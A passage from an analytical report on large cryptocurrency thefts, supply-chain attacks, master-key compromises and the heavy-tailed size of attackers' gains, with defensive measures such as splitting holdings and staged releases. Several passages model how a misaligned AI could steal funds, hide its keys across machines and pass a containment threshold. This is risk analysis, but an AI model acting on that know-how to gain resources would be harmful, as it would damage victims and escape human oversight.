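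Bybit's signers all relied on the same web page. Suppose the thief also has a 10% chance of altering that page, and each signer then has a 10% chance of noticing something odd on the hardware wallet. All three miss it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, so the theft succeeds about 7.3% of the time. That is 73 times as often as stealing the keys would. These numbers are invented, but similar ones would also give a large difference.

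Adding signers does little to fix this. With ten signers, the chance of stealing every key falls to one in ten billion, but the chance that everyone misses the warning is still 35%. The real chance would be higher, because people looking at the same unreadable digits tend to make the same mistake, and each may assume the others have checked.

A check that did not depend on the page would have helped. Rivas and colleagues suggest an internal service that compares each transaction with a fixed policy before it goes out. They also think Bybit should have used a simpler wallet program that could make payments but not run other people's code. Such a wallet would have had no instruction for the attackers to misuse in this way.

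### Drift, KelpDAO and Binance

In April 2026, the next large thefts attributed to North Korea hit two financial services that run as programs on a blockchain. Drift Protocol, a trading platform, lost about $285 million and KelpDAO lost about $292 million, according to *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026) by TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency. TRM Labs describes both as sophisticated compromises of infrastructure, meaning the systems, passwords and signing arrangements that control the money. Neither theft exploited a bug in the programs themselves.

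*Crypto Hacks H1 2026* (Sypalo and Syrotin, 2026) describes how the KelpDAO thieves lost $71 million, or 24% of what they stole, on Arbitrum, a network whose elected Security Council has emergency powers. The council temporarily rewrote one of the network's core programs so that it could impersonate the thieves, moved the money out of their reach, and then restored the program.

In the Drift case, the thieves took some of the money in USDC, a digital token worth one dollar. Its issuer, Circle, can freeze the tokens in any account, but it declined to do so without a request from law enforcement or a court order. Tether, which issues a competing dollar token, provided $127.5 million to help compensate Drift's users. News reports often add compensation like this to recovered funds, but only recovery reduces the amount the thieves can use.

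Bybit's record lasted until October 29, 2026, when thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. They emptied its hot wallets, which are connected to the internet so that customers can withdraw money quickly. Most of the stolen funds left within about 20 minutes, on ten blockchains, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026).

As at Safe, the attackers started with one employee's computer. In its *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, Binance said it suspected that the attacker had used an engineer's laptop to reach a service that could submit withdrawals. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, reports the exchange's later account that the hackers used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's internal AI tools. The preparation took months, according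 to TechRadar's *FBI seizes tools used by North Korean hackers* (2026), which also attributes the theft to the group TraderTraitor.

Binance found no evidence that any private key had leaked. Donnelly (2026), in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened*, explains that an exchange's hot wallets have to pay out around the clock without a person approving each payment, and that Binance's own systems signed every transaction the attacker wrote. The thieves had to deceive three people at Bybit, but at Binance they only had to reach the system that issued payment orders. Donnelly adds that another exchange, Bitget, had lost $387 million in the same way five weeks earlier.

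The amount is unusually large even for this group. The Block's *North Korea accounts for 76% of 2026 crypto hack losses* (2026) reports that in April 2026 TRM Labs put all North Korean cryptocurrency theft since 2017 at just over $6 billion. The Binance thieves took about the same amount in less than half an hour.

### Where did the Bybit money go?

After a theft like this, anyone can watch the money move, because the blockchain shows the sending and receiving addresses for each transfer, though not the owners' names. Laundering therefore means breaking the visible link between the theft and where the thief spends the money.

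The FBI's notice of February 26, 2025, listed 51 addresses connected with the Bybit theft. In early March, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said the thieves had converted 83% of the funds into bitcoin and spread it across 6,954 wallets, The Hacker News reported. He estimated that 77% of the money was still traceable, 20% had "gone dark" and 3% was frozen.

Global Ledger, another tracing company, published later figures in its *2025 Laundering Race Report* (2026), a study of 255 thefts. The report found that $1.38 billion, or 95% of the Bybit money, had passed through bridges, services that move value from one blockchain to another. Many bridges are automatic programs, so nobody can refuse a customer. Defenders had frozen $72 million and recovered $38 million. If these amounts do not overlap, they total 7.6% of the theft, and the thieves had kept about 92%.

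Bybit is still trying to recover the money, and in August 2026 it announced that it had sued North Korea and the Lazarus Group and obtained a court order freezing stolen assets (Bybit, 2026). Such an order can bind an exchange or token issuer that holds some of the money, but it has no practical effect on bitcoin in a wallet whose key is held in North Korea.

The 92% is an upper limit on what the thieves could use. It includes money they had already converted, money they could probably still launder, and money in addresses that every large exchange has blacklisted. Only 20% was untraceable after the first two weeks. The usable share in early 2026 was probably between these two numbers.

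### What share do thieves keep?

In August 2016 a hacker stole 119,754 bitcoin, then worth about $72 million, from the exchange Bitfinex. In February 2022 the US Justice Department announced that it had seized about 94,000 of them and arrested a couple in New York, Ilya Lichtenstein and Heather Morgan. In the more than five years before the seizure, only about a fifth of the coins had left the wallet the hacker first sent them to. Investigators got the rest by finding the private keys in Lichtenstein's online storage.

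In August 2021 someone exploited a flaw in Poly Network, a bridge, and took about $610 million. Tether froze $33 million of it, and over the next two weeks the hacker gave back nearly everything else.

| Theft | Amount stolen | Frozen, seized or returned | Most the thieves could have kept | Date of figures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitfinex, 2016 | 119,754 bitcoin | About 94,000 bitcoin | 21% | February 2022 | US Justice Department |
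| Poly Network, 2021 | $610 million | Nearly all | Close to 0% | August 2021 | Poly Network |
| Bybit, 2025 | $1.46 billion | $111 million | 92% | Early 2026 | Global Ledger |
| Drift, 2026 | $285 million | No freeze reported | 100% | July 2026 | Sypalo and Syrotin |
| KelpDAO, 2026 | $292 million | $71 million | 76% | July 2026 | Sypalo and Syrotin |
| Binance, 2026 | $6.3 billion | $2.85 billion | 55% | November 2026 | Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) |

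Bitfinex and Poly Network are famous partly because they are unusual. Across all the thefts in Global Ledger's study of 2025, defenders or the thieves themselves had frozen 9.5% of the money and victims had got back 6.5%. The other 84% was neither frozen nor returned. The frozen share slightly overstates defenders' success, because more than a fifth of it comes from the Iranian exchange Nobitex, whose attackers destroyed $84 million as a symbolic act. Recovery has improved since, and Sypalo and Syrotin report that victims got back 10.9% of the value stolen in the first half of 2026.

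How much thieves can keep depends heavily on the type of asset. The thieves who hacked Binance took about $2.6 billion in dollar tokens, which their issuers can freeze. According to Novaknown, Tether acted 37 minutes after the main sweep and Circle three minutes later, and together they froze about $1.8 billion. The total rose as they found more accounts, and figures in White's *Binance hacked for around as much as $5.5 billion, some frozen* imply that they eventually froze about 91% of the stolen dollar tokens. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer that could do the same, and Donnelly counted $3.33 billion in assets that nobody could freeze.

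Thieves can try to avoid a freeze by exchanging dollar tokens for ether as soon as they have them. Those who robbed Binance had more than half an hour to do this and still lost most of their tokens, perhaps because swapping more than two billion dollars at once would have worsened the price they got. The proceeds of a smaller theft would be easier to convert in time. Freezing also depends on the issuer's willingness to act, as the Drift case showed.

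The thief's identity matters at least as much. Lichtenstein lived in the United States, where the police could search his accounts. Other thieves have returned money because they feared prosecution or wanted to spend some of it openly. The attackers of the trading platform GMX gave back about 90% in exchange for a reward, according to Global Ledger, and whoever robbed the lending service Loopscale returned everything after being promised no legal action. Sypalo and Syrotin list three more cases in 2026 in which thieves kept about 10% and returned the rest.

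A thief who accepts one of these deals must think that safely keeping 10% is better than trying to launder all the stolen cryptocurrency. For someone who could go to prison, the usable value of the haul may therefore be less than 10% of the amount stolen. North Korea's hackers do not face that choice, because their own government employs them and no foreign police force can reach them.

Like them, a misaligned AI could not go to prison, and a promise not to prosecute would be worth little to it. But it would have no friendly state to protect its machines, and anyone who seized a computer holding its private keys could take the money, as investigators did with Lichtenstein's. It could guard against this by dividing the money among many keys on different machines, if it controlled enough machines.

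### How quickly can thieves use the money?

Hackers get stolen money faster than almost anything else they take, and they need few people to exploit it. Unlike the SolarWinds intruders, who worked by hand, a thief who controls a wallet can empty it with a few transactions, so the share of its reachable contents that the thief exploits is close to 100%.

Laundering is slower, especially for large sums. In about three quarters of the cases in Global Ledger's study, the thieves first moved the money before the public knew about the theft, and in the fastest case they did so two seconds after it. But getting all of the money to an exchange or a mixer took 9.3 days on average. A mixer is a service that pools many people's coins and pays them out again so that outsiders cannot tell whose are whose.

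A mixer can hide a transaction only among other transactions. Tornado Cash, the most popular mixer, received about $2.05 billion on Ethereum in 2025, of which Global Ledger classed $655 million as coming from high-risk sources such as hacks and scams. That leaves about $1.4 billion from other sources to hide stolen coins among. The unfrozen part of the Binance haul is more than twice as large, so if the thieves sent it all through Tornado Cash within a year, most of the coins coming out would be stolen. A thief with $1 million does not have this problem, so the share a thief can use probably falls as thefts get larger, at least over the first months.

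The Binance case fits this so far. On November 22, 24 days after the theft, Radar Digital reported that the tracing company Elliptic had followed $149 million in bitcoin into coinjoins, a form of mixing in which many people combine their payments into one transaction. Another $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the attack. With the frozen money, that accounts for about $5.35 billion, roughly $1 billion less than the total stolen. Falling prices might explain the gap, or the thieves may have laundered more by other routes, so they had hidden somewhere between 2% and 17% of what they stole.

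Much stolen money stays where it is for a long time. Global Ledger found that 49% of the value stolen in 2025 was unspent, and it thinks that attackers are deliberately waiting until fewer people are watching. Waiting has its own risk, because every month gives defenders another chance to seize the funds. If thieves launder a fraction h of the remaining money each month and defenders seize a fraction c, the share that the thieves eventually launder is

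h/(h + c)

If h is 5%, roughly the lower estimate for the unfrozen Binance money, and c is 1%, the thieves would keep five sixths of the money but need about a year to launder the first half. If defenders raised c to 5%, the thieves would keep only half.

Seizures are less regular than in this formula. US authorities recovered almost none of the coins stolen from Bitfinex for years, then seized four fifths of them in one operation because the thief had left most of them in one place. By November 13, 2026, US authorities had court permission to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of the frozen Binance money, according to TechRadar. The first major recovery came in early December, when Binance got back $28 million, according to The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026). Freezing money still denies it to the thieves, even if the owner waits years to get it back.

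A thief has to convert even well-hidden cryptocurrency to buy computers or labour, unless the seller accepts it, and the conversion usually goes through an exchange that checks its customers' identity. By contrast, an attacker can run programs on stolen machines immediately, but each machine requires a separate intrusion and its owner may switch it off.

The growth model should therefore count stolen money in the actor's resources, x, only as it becomes usable. A theft like the one at Binance would still raise x very quickly, because it multiplies what the actor had before by far more than freezing and delay reduce it. For an actor that starts with $10,000, reaching $6.3 billion takes a little over 19 doublings. If defenders froze everything except the $149 million that Elliptic saw entering coinjoins, they would remove almost 98% of the stolen money, but the actor's resources would still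 double nearly 14 times.

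## Why does compromising one target sometimes open thousands of others?

A single break-in can open thousands of others when many people depend on the same thing, such as an update server, a piece of shared code, a master key, a popular program or a common vault. The effort an attacker needs depends on how well one organisation protects that thing, while the attacker's reach depends on how many others rely on it, so the two need not match. In 2017, for example, hackers got into the world's largest container shipping line through a Ukrainian tax program.

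### Update channels

In the spring of 2017, hackers took control of the updates for M.E.Doc, a program that Ukrainian companies used for accounting and tax returns. Reuters reported that it ran on about a million computers. The security firm ESET later found a backdoor in three updates, from April, May and June. The backdoor collected each company's official registration number, so the attackers knew which company's computer they were on. It received commands from M.E.Doc's own update server, so its traffic looked normal.

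On June 27 the attackers used this access to release NotPetya, a program that looked like ransomware but scrambled disks beyond repair. It spread across company networks using stolen passwords and a known Windows flaw, and it left Ukraine through the networks of multinational companies. The shipping line Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers, according to its chairman. The White House estimated the worldwide damage at about $10 billion, and the American and British governments blamed the Russian military.

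The attack did huge damage but gave the attackers almost nothing they could use. Victims paid them roughly $10,000 in ransom, the wrecked computers were useless to them, and Ukrainian police seized the company's servers a week later.

On July 19, 2024, an accident at the security company CrowdStrike showed how quickly one update channel can reach millions of computers. The company sent a faulty data file to computers running its Falcon program, which works deep inside Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers by Microsoft's estimate, or roughly 110,000 a minute. These were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. An attacker who controlled this channel could have put a backdoor on as many machines in the same time, and without crashes to reveal it, CrowdStrike might have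 taken months to notice.

The usual safeguard is staged release, in which the maker sends an update to a few machines first and continues only if nothing goes wrong. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of those computers and watched them for an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed. The company already let customers stay on an older version of Falcon, but that setting did not cover data files. It has since introduced staged release for data files too.

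Staged release catches only visible failures. The malware in SolarWinds' Orion updates stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation, so every stage would have looked healthy.

Independent rebuilding works better against that kind of tampering. A second party compiles the same source code on separate machines and checks that the result matches the maker's copy bit for bit. The SolarWinds intruders left the source code unchanged, so a rebuilt copy would have differed from the tampered one. SolarWinds has since begun to build its software in several separate environments and compare the results. Volunteers for the Linux distribution Debian can reproduce over 90% of its packages in tests, but few users check a package this way before installing it. Outsiders cannot rebuild most commercial software because its makers keep the source code secret.

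### Shared code

The largest collection of shared code is npm, where programmers download packages written in JavaScript, the main language of web pages. Most packages depend on others, so installing one may install dozens.

A few people can therefore affect a large part of the registry. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann et al., 2019) counts the maintainers who could each affect more than 10,000 packages, directly or through chains of dependencies, and finds 59 in 2015 and 391 in 2018. Twenty maintainers acting together could have affected more than half of all packages. *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (2021) reports an average of 1.7 maintainers per package across 1.5 million packages, so there is often no colleague to question a strange release.

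On September 8, 2025, an attacker tricked one npm maintainer with a fake security email and published malicious versions of 18 packages that together had more than two billion downloads a week. The malicious versions were available for about two hours, and the security firm Wiz found them in one in ten of the cloud systems it examined. The attacker earned less than $50 by the first count and several hundred dollars by later ones.

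The profit was small mostly because of how the attacker chose to use the access. When someone made a cryptocurrency payment in a web browser, the malicious code replaced the recipient's address with the attacker's. The attacker made money only if a website adopted the new version within those two hours and a visitor paid through it. The attacker could have used the same access to steal programmers' passwords instead, and a week later other attackers did that with a worm (a program that spreads by itself) called Shai-Hulud. A second version followed in November. The company behind Trust Wallet, a cryptocurrency wallet, thinks passwords exposed in the November attack later helped thieves steal $8.5 million from its users.

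A descendant of that worm caused one of the largest npm compromises of 2026. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) describes how attackers took over the account of the maintainer of keyv, a package for storing data, on August 4. Their worm collected login details from every machine that installed a poisoned package. When it found an npm publishing token, which works like a password for programs, it poisoned the packages that the token's owner maintained. The worm spread from that one account to more than 430 packages. A Russian-language report, *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026), counts 2,212 malicious releases of 444 packages and notes that 1,703 packages depend on keyv. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gives a figure three times as high. The counts may cover different stages of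 the attack or use different definitions of an infected package.

The number of machines that ran ChainDrop must be far smaller than the two billion monthly installs. That total works out to about 2.8 million installs an hour, many of them by automatic systems that download the same package repeatedly. Many projects also stay on a fixed older version.

Popularity still matters a great deal. Researchers at the data company Databricks studied about 5,400 malicious npm packages published between December 2025 and October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study*, 7% were legitimate packages that attackers had hijacked, but these accounted for more than 99% of downloads. The average hijacked package therefore had over a thousand times as many downloads as the average package attackers created themselves. The researchers used each package's total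 monthly downloads rather than downloads of the malicious version alone, so these figures measure popularity.

npm has tried to make stolen tokens less useful. In December 2025 it revoked its old long-lived tokens, and it encourages "trusted publishing", in which an approved build system publishes a package without one. The share of malicious packages that searched for npm tokens peaked at 22% in March 2026 and stayed below 5% from May, EconoTimes reports. That suggests the tokens had become less valuable, but attackers found another way in. In June they republished all of one company's packages in a single day through trusted publishing, and in August they reached the most popular victims through compromised build systems.

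ChainDrop also got past a related safeguard, the signed record that npm can attach to a package to show which build system made it and from what source code. The poisoned versions had valid records because the attackers had added their files to the real source code and the real build system had published the result. An independent rebuild from that source would have produced the same malicious package.

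### Master credentials

An attacker with a master credential does not need to put anything on the victims' machines. For example, when someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, Microsoft issues a digital pass signed with a secret key. The service accepts any pass with a valid signature, so whoever has the key can create passes for other people's mailboxes.

In May 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, and links to China, began doing this with a stolen key. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, found that the group had read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary. The hackers also downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department. They had access for at least six weeks, and the State Department noticed only because it paid for extra logs and had written its own alert for unusual access.

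Two failures had made the key more powerful than it should have been. Microsoft had created it in 2016 and should have retired it in 2021. But the company replaced such keys by hand, and it stopped doing so after one replacement contributed to a large outage, even though it did not yet have an automatic system. The key was meant only for personal accounts, but a programming mistake let it open business and government accounts as well.

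Short-lived keys limit how long a theft is useful. If a company replaces a key every 90 days and thieves are equally likely to steal it on any day, they can use it for 45 days on average. Replacing keys helps much less if the thieves are still inside the network and can steal the next one. Separate keys limit how many accounts one theft opens. A company with a hundred groups of customers could give each group its own key, though this would achieve little if all hundred keys were stored on the same computer.

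After the intrusion, Microsoft moved its signing keys into special hardware that replaces them automatically. Short lifetimes are also becoming standard for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. In 2025, browser makers and certificate companies agreed to cut the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and to 47 in 2029. Website owners will have to automate the replacement, and a failed replacement can take a site offline. Microsoft had kept its old key because it feared such a failure.

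### A flaw in a popular program

Attackers who know of a flaw in a popular program can exploit it without breaking into the program's maker, but they have to attack each user separately. If they do break into the maker, they can send out a malicious update that installs itself on users' machines.

MOVEit is a program that companies use to send large files. Over a US holiday weekend in late May 2023, the criminal group Clop used a zero-day flaw to copy files from MOVEit servers around the world. The maker released a fix on May 31, four days after the mass attack began. The security company Emsisoft eventually counted more than 2,700 affected organisations and about 96 million people whose data Clop had taken.

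Many of those organisations had never used MOVEit, but a payroll company or pension service that worked for them had. Coveware, which negotiates with such gangs, estimated that Clop would earn $75–100 million. That averages about $27,000–36,000 per affected organisation, although only a few paid. The investigation firm Kroll found signs that Clop had been testing the flaw since 2021. Unlike the SolarWinds intruders, Clop then attacked as many servers as it could at once, presumably because it expected a fix within days.

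Deleting files after delivery would have helped most victims, because many MOVEit servers had become archives, although the software is meant for transferring files. Faster patching would not have helped most of them, since Clop had finished its attack before there was a patch.

PHP, a programming language, is used far more widely than MOVEit. By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use it (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). On October 21, 2026, its developers released fixes for two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a web server. In one of them, if a request hit PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid.

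The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes how the memory flaw went unfixed for two years after a developer saw the first signs of it. In 2024, nobody knew how to exploit it, every possible fix would have broken something, and the small security team could not agree on one. On August 11, 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif sent in a working attack. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day, and Wiz did so two weeks later.

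Those reports suggest that attackers with similar tools could have found it too. The researchers had an advantage because several of them were taking part in organised security reviews of PHP. But Amazon saw some exploitation before the announcement, according to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026). Whittaker thinks highly skilled attackers had either stolen the details or discovered the flaws themselves.

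*PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes and millions by the following day. Five days after the release, there was no public report of a successful attack on a real organisation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The attackers had succeeded only against decoys. Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity, recorded 35 break-ins on servers he had deliberately configured to make the attack easy.

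Part of the reason is that the flaws are hard to exploit. An attack that works on one server may fail on another with different settings, so a flaw in 70% of websites did not give anyone a way into all of them. But this protection may be weak. The security firm Trail of Bits built an attack that works on ordinary servers under load, according to its chief executive, and kept it private. If that is right, many websites escaped partly because people who could reliably attack them chose not to.

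Whittaker says the plan to give the largest web hosting companies the fixes before the public release also helped. The secret held for about ten weeks but leaked in the last two days. Greig reports that Calif published a video of its attack by mistake, and that the software company Chainguard released the fix early, which let attackers study it.

By early December, Irei was asking whether the industry had overreacted (*PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026). The lack of a disaster is not good evidence that it had, since the reaction may have prevented one. Many servers are also still vulnerable. An analysis cited by Greig found PHP on 5.1 million internet addresses, at least 758,000 of which ran versions too old to receive the fixes. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems may never get a patch.

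### Pooled holdings

Banks and exchanges keep many people's money together, so one fraudulent order can move a large sum. In February 2016, hackers inside the network of Bangladesh's central bank sent 35 payment orders, totaling $951 million, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where the country kept some of its reserves. The New York bank carried out five, worth $101 million, and held the other thirty for review. Another bank then stopped a $20 million transfer because the hackers had misspelled the recipient's name. The thieves got $81 million, or 8.5% of what they had requested.

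The delay was partly luck. Reuters reported that many of the orders drew attention because an address included the word "Jupiter", which was also the name of a company under US sanctions. But the case shows how much money a pause can save when someone uses it to check the payment. Binance's systems allowed no such pause and signed every transaction the thieves wrote.

An exchange can make the pause deliberate by capping how much leaves its wallets each hour. Its largest loss is then

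cap per hour × hours until someone notices

With a withdrawal cap of $100 million an hour, thieves who had two hours would get at most $200 million, but the cap would also slow honest customers. After the Bybit theft, worried customers withdrew about $4 billion within a day or so. Under this cap, that would take 40 hours, and a wait that long might frighten more people into leaving.

The other option is to split the money. Japan requires exchanges to keep at least 95% of customers' cryptocurrency offline, which limits what thieves can take from wallets connected to the internet, but the rule doesn't cap how much an offline wallet can hold. Bybit's money was offline, but it was all in one wallet, and all the signers used the same web page.

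### The largest concentration sets the largest jump

In all these cases the attacker could reach only what the compromised target controlled. The most an attacker can gain from a single compromise is therefore the largest amount that any one target controls. Defenders can estimate this maximum without knowing anything about the attacker, by looking for the update channel, account, key or wallet that controls the most.

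Dividing assets among separate targets makes very large losses less likely, even when it does not lower the average loss. Suppose an exchange keeps $5 billion in one vault that has a 2% chance of being robbed each year. The expected loss is $100 million a year. If the exchange divides the money equally among ten vaults, each with an independent 2% chance of being robbed, the expected loss is still $100 million. The chance of at least one theft rises from 2% to 18%, but the chance of losing $1.5 billion or more falls from 2% to less than 0.1%.

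Containment depends mainly on how much an AI can gain from a single compromise. If a hostile AI needs $1 billion to become unstoppable, ten thefts of $500 million, years apart, give people a chance to respond after each, while a single theft of $5 billion puts it past that threshold before anyone can respond.

This calculation assumes that the vaults fail independently. They would not if they all relied on one signing page, as Bybit's signers did. Shared parts like this are easy to overlook. Most of MOVEit's indirect victims had probably never heard of the program, and a company with two internet suppliers may find that both use the same security software.

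A chain of break-ins can also exceed the limit for any single one. ChainDrop started with one maintainer's account and used the tokens it found to take over other people's packages. The largest V therefore has to include whatever the attacker can reach with the keys and passwords exposed by the first break-in.

Concentration also helps defenders. A few large hosting companies could protect much of the web from the PHP flaws before most people had heard of them, while small servers with no full-time staff are the most likely to stay unpatched. Microsoft could shut Storm-0558 out of many mailboxes by cancelling one key. Splitting a target may therefore make each part easier to break into. If each of the ten vaults had a 5% chance of failing each year instead of 2%, the expected loss would rise to $250 million, and the chance of losing $1.5 billion or more would be about 1.2%. That is still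 lower than the single vault's 2%, but much of the benefit of splitting would be lost.

### How well do the limits work, and what do they cost?

No single measure would have stopped all the attacks on updates and shared code. A third common proposal is a waiting period, in which users install a new version only after it has been public for about a week. The table compares all three.

| Case | Staged release | Independent rebuilding | Waiting a week |
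|---|---|---|---|
| M.E.Doc, 2017 | Unlikely to help, because the backdoor stayed quiet for weeks | Unclear, because the attackers may have had the source code | No |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | No | Yes | No |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | Partly, because development versions received it first | Only with a check against the public source code | No |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Yes | No, because the maker's own file was faulty | Yes |
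| ChainDrop, 2026 | Perhaps | No | Probably, because researchers found it within a day |

There is some evidence for waiting periods. In November 2025, William Woodruff, an engineer who works on open-source security, looked at ten supply-chain attacks and found that eight had lasted less than a week before someone discovered them. A two-week wait would have avoided all but one. pnpm, a popular tool for installing npm packages, had added a setting for this two months earlier. But Woodruff's sample leaves out any attacks that no one has discovered yet.

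Security companies scan new npm packages automatically, so they can discover an attack before it harms anyone, even if everyone else waits to install new versions. Waiting is more likely to delay the discovery of attacks like the one on XZ, which Freund found because he was using the new version.

Waiting a week to install updates also delays security fixes, which is the larger drawback. Suppose a company has a 2% chance each year of installing a poisoned update, and a week's delay would avoid 80% of those. Waiting then lowers its risk by 1.6 percentage points. If both kinds of break-in do equal harm, the company is better off not waiting when the delay gives attackers more than a 1.6% chance each year of breaking in through a flaw that a fix would have closed. The PHP attempts went from thousands to millions within about a day of the announcement, so a week can be far too long for a program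 that faces the internet.

Patching in a hurry is also disruptive. Greig reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the PHP release, and Constantin reports that Japanese banks and airlines suspended services. Untested fixes can break systems too, as happened to CrowdStrike's customers after a security update.

Companies can reduce the conflict by installing security fixes immediately and delaying other updates. But they then have to decide which updates are really security fixes, and an attacker can disguise a malicious change as a fix, much as Jia Tan did with XZ.

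## How often does a single action yield a very large gain?

About one in a hundred recorded cryptocurrency thefts takes more than a thousand times as much as the typical theft. A few events also make up much of the total in breach records and insurance claims. We know far less about how often any one attacker can expect such a gain, because hardly anyone records failed attempts.

### Cryptocurrency thefts

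Cryptocurrency offers the best data on attackers' gains, because the thief receives what the victim loses and the blockchain shows the amount. In an analysis that Asia Times republished, the tracing company Chainalysis counted more than $3.4 billion stolen between January and early December 2025, including $1.5 billion in the Bybit theft. The three largest thefts accounted for 69% of all losses from services such as exchanges. The largest was more than 1,000 times the median, the highest ratio Chainalysis had recorded.

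The ratio depends on which thefts one counts. Chainalysis also found about 158,000 thefts from personal wallets in 2025, worth $713 million in total, or about $4,500 each on average. It must have left these out of the median. With them included, the median could not have been much above $9,000, because a median of positive amounts is never more than twice their average. The Bybit theft would then have been over 160,000 times the median.

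Counts for the first half of 2026 show how much such choices matter. The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026* (2026) reports figures from Immunefi, a company that pays researchers for reporting flaws. Unchained (2026) reports figures from the security firm Blockaid, and CertiK's *Hack3D* (2026) provides a third set. The last column shows each total divided by the $292 million that KelpDAO lost.

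| Counted by | Source | Incidents | Total stolen | Total ÷ largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRM Labs | TRM Labs | 207 | $972 million | 3.3 |
| Immunefi | The Block | 207 | $972 million | 3.3 |
| Blockaid | Unchained | 212 | $1.1 billion | 3.8 |
| Global Ledger | Sypalo and Syrotin | 224 | $1.32 billion | 4.5 |
| CertiK | CertiK | 344 | $1.31 billion | 4.5 |

Immunefi and TRM Labs report exactly the same numbers, so one of them probably used the other's data.

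Phishing explains most of the gap between TRM Labs' and Global Ledger's figures. TRM Labs counts only hacks and exploits, while Global Ledger also includes 14 phishing cases worth about $290 million. Nearly all of that money came from a single Trezor wallet, a device people use to store their own cryptocurrency. Without the phishing cases, Global Ledger's totals drop to 210 incidents and a little over $1 billion.

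Blockaid found 3.4 times as many incidents in these six months as in all of 2025, which implies about 62 for that year. But TRM Labs recorded 83 in the first half of 2025 alone, and Global Ledger studied 255 for the full year. Much of Blockaid's increase may therefore come from better detection. TRM Labs counted about two and a half times as many thefts in the first half of 2026 as in the first half of 2025.

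Loss totals vary much less than incident counts because every count includes the few large thefts, and the small ones add little money. Another firm, Quill Audits, counted only 87 hacks but $935 million in losses, according to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026). EconoTimes' *Third-Quarter Crypto Security Losses Rise 56.2% in One Tally* (2026) reported one third-quarter count of 268 incidents and $1.28 billion in losses, and another of 107 incidents and $1.18 billion.

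In TRM Labs' data, the median hack cost $219,000 and the average was $4.7 million. The KelpDAO theft was about 1,300 times the median, and the Binance theft in October was about 29,000 times the median. Adding the Binance theft to the 207 earlier hacks would raise the average to about $35 million.

### How heavy is the tail?

A distribution is heavy-tailed if very large events are rare but common enough to dominate the total. The simplest example is a power law, in which

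P(size greater than y) ∝ y^(−a)

and a is the tail exponent. If a is 1, thefts above $100 million are a tenth as common as thefts above $10 million. Thefts of $100 million to $1 billion then add up to as much money as thefts of $10 million to $100 million. If a is 0.74, thefts above $100 million are 18% as common as thefts above $10 million, because 10^(−0.74) is 0.18. Each tenfold band then contains 1.8 times as much money as the band below it.

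The best-known estimate for cyber attacks comes from *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2010), which covers 956 thefts and losses of personal records between 2000 and 2008, mostly in the United States. The estimated tail exponent for breaches of at least 70,000 records was 0.7 ± 0.1. It stayed the same while the number of breaches rose steeply until mid-2006, and it was about the same for companies, schools, government agencies and medical organisations.

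Maillart and Sornette attribute breach sizes mostly to the sizes of the victims. The number of organisations with more than S employees is roughly proportional to 1/S, and the largest breaches in the data grew as S^1.3. These two facts alone would give a tail exponent of 1/1.3, or 0.77. Because this is close to the measured 0.7, they infer that an attacker who is already inside needs little more effort to take many records than to take a few, so the size of the gain depends mostly on which organisation the attacker gets into.

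Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest interpreted similar data differently. In *Hype and Heavy Tails* (2016), they studied about ten years of American breaches and found that the sizes fit a lognormal distribution well, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. A lognormal distribution can also produce huge outliers, but its tail falls off faster and faster, so its average is finite. They found no increase in the size or frequency of breaches over the decade, and they attributed the record-breaking cases in the news to chance draws from a heavy-tailed distribution.

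The disagreement comes partly from the choice of data. Maillart and Sornette fitted their power law only to large breaches, and found that it did not fit those below 70,000 records. A lognormal curve can fit the smaller breaches too. The two curves can look almost the same over the range of past events, but they differ greatly for events a hundred times larger than any so far.

Studies of financial losses disagree even more. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) used a commercial database of cyber incidents from 2008 to 2020 and estimated tail exponents mostly below 0.5, which is an extremely heavy tail. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022) analysed about 61,000 losses that victims had reported to the French Gendarmerie, the police force for rural areas and small towns,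 and estimated an exponent of 1.24, which means a finite average.

The French victims were mainly individuals and small businesses, so few had millions to lose. If a loss depends mainly on the victim's size, data without large victims should have a lighter tail. The exponent of 1.24 is also less certain than its narrow range of 1.21 to 1.26 suggests. Dacorogna and colleagues also tried a standard method and got an exponent of about 1.04, with a range from 0.73 to 1.8.

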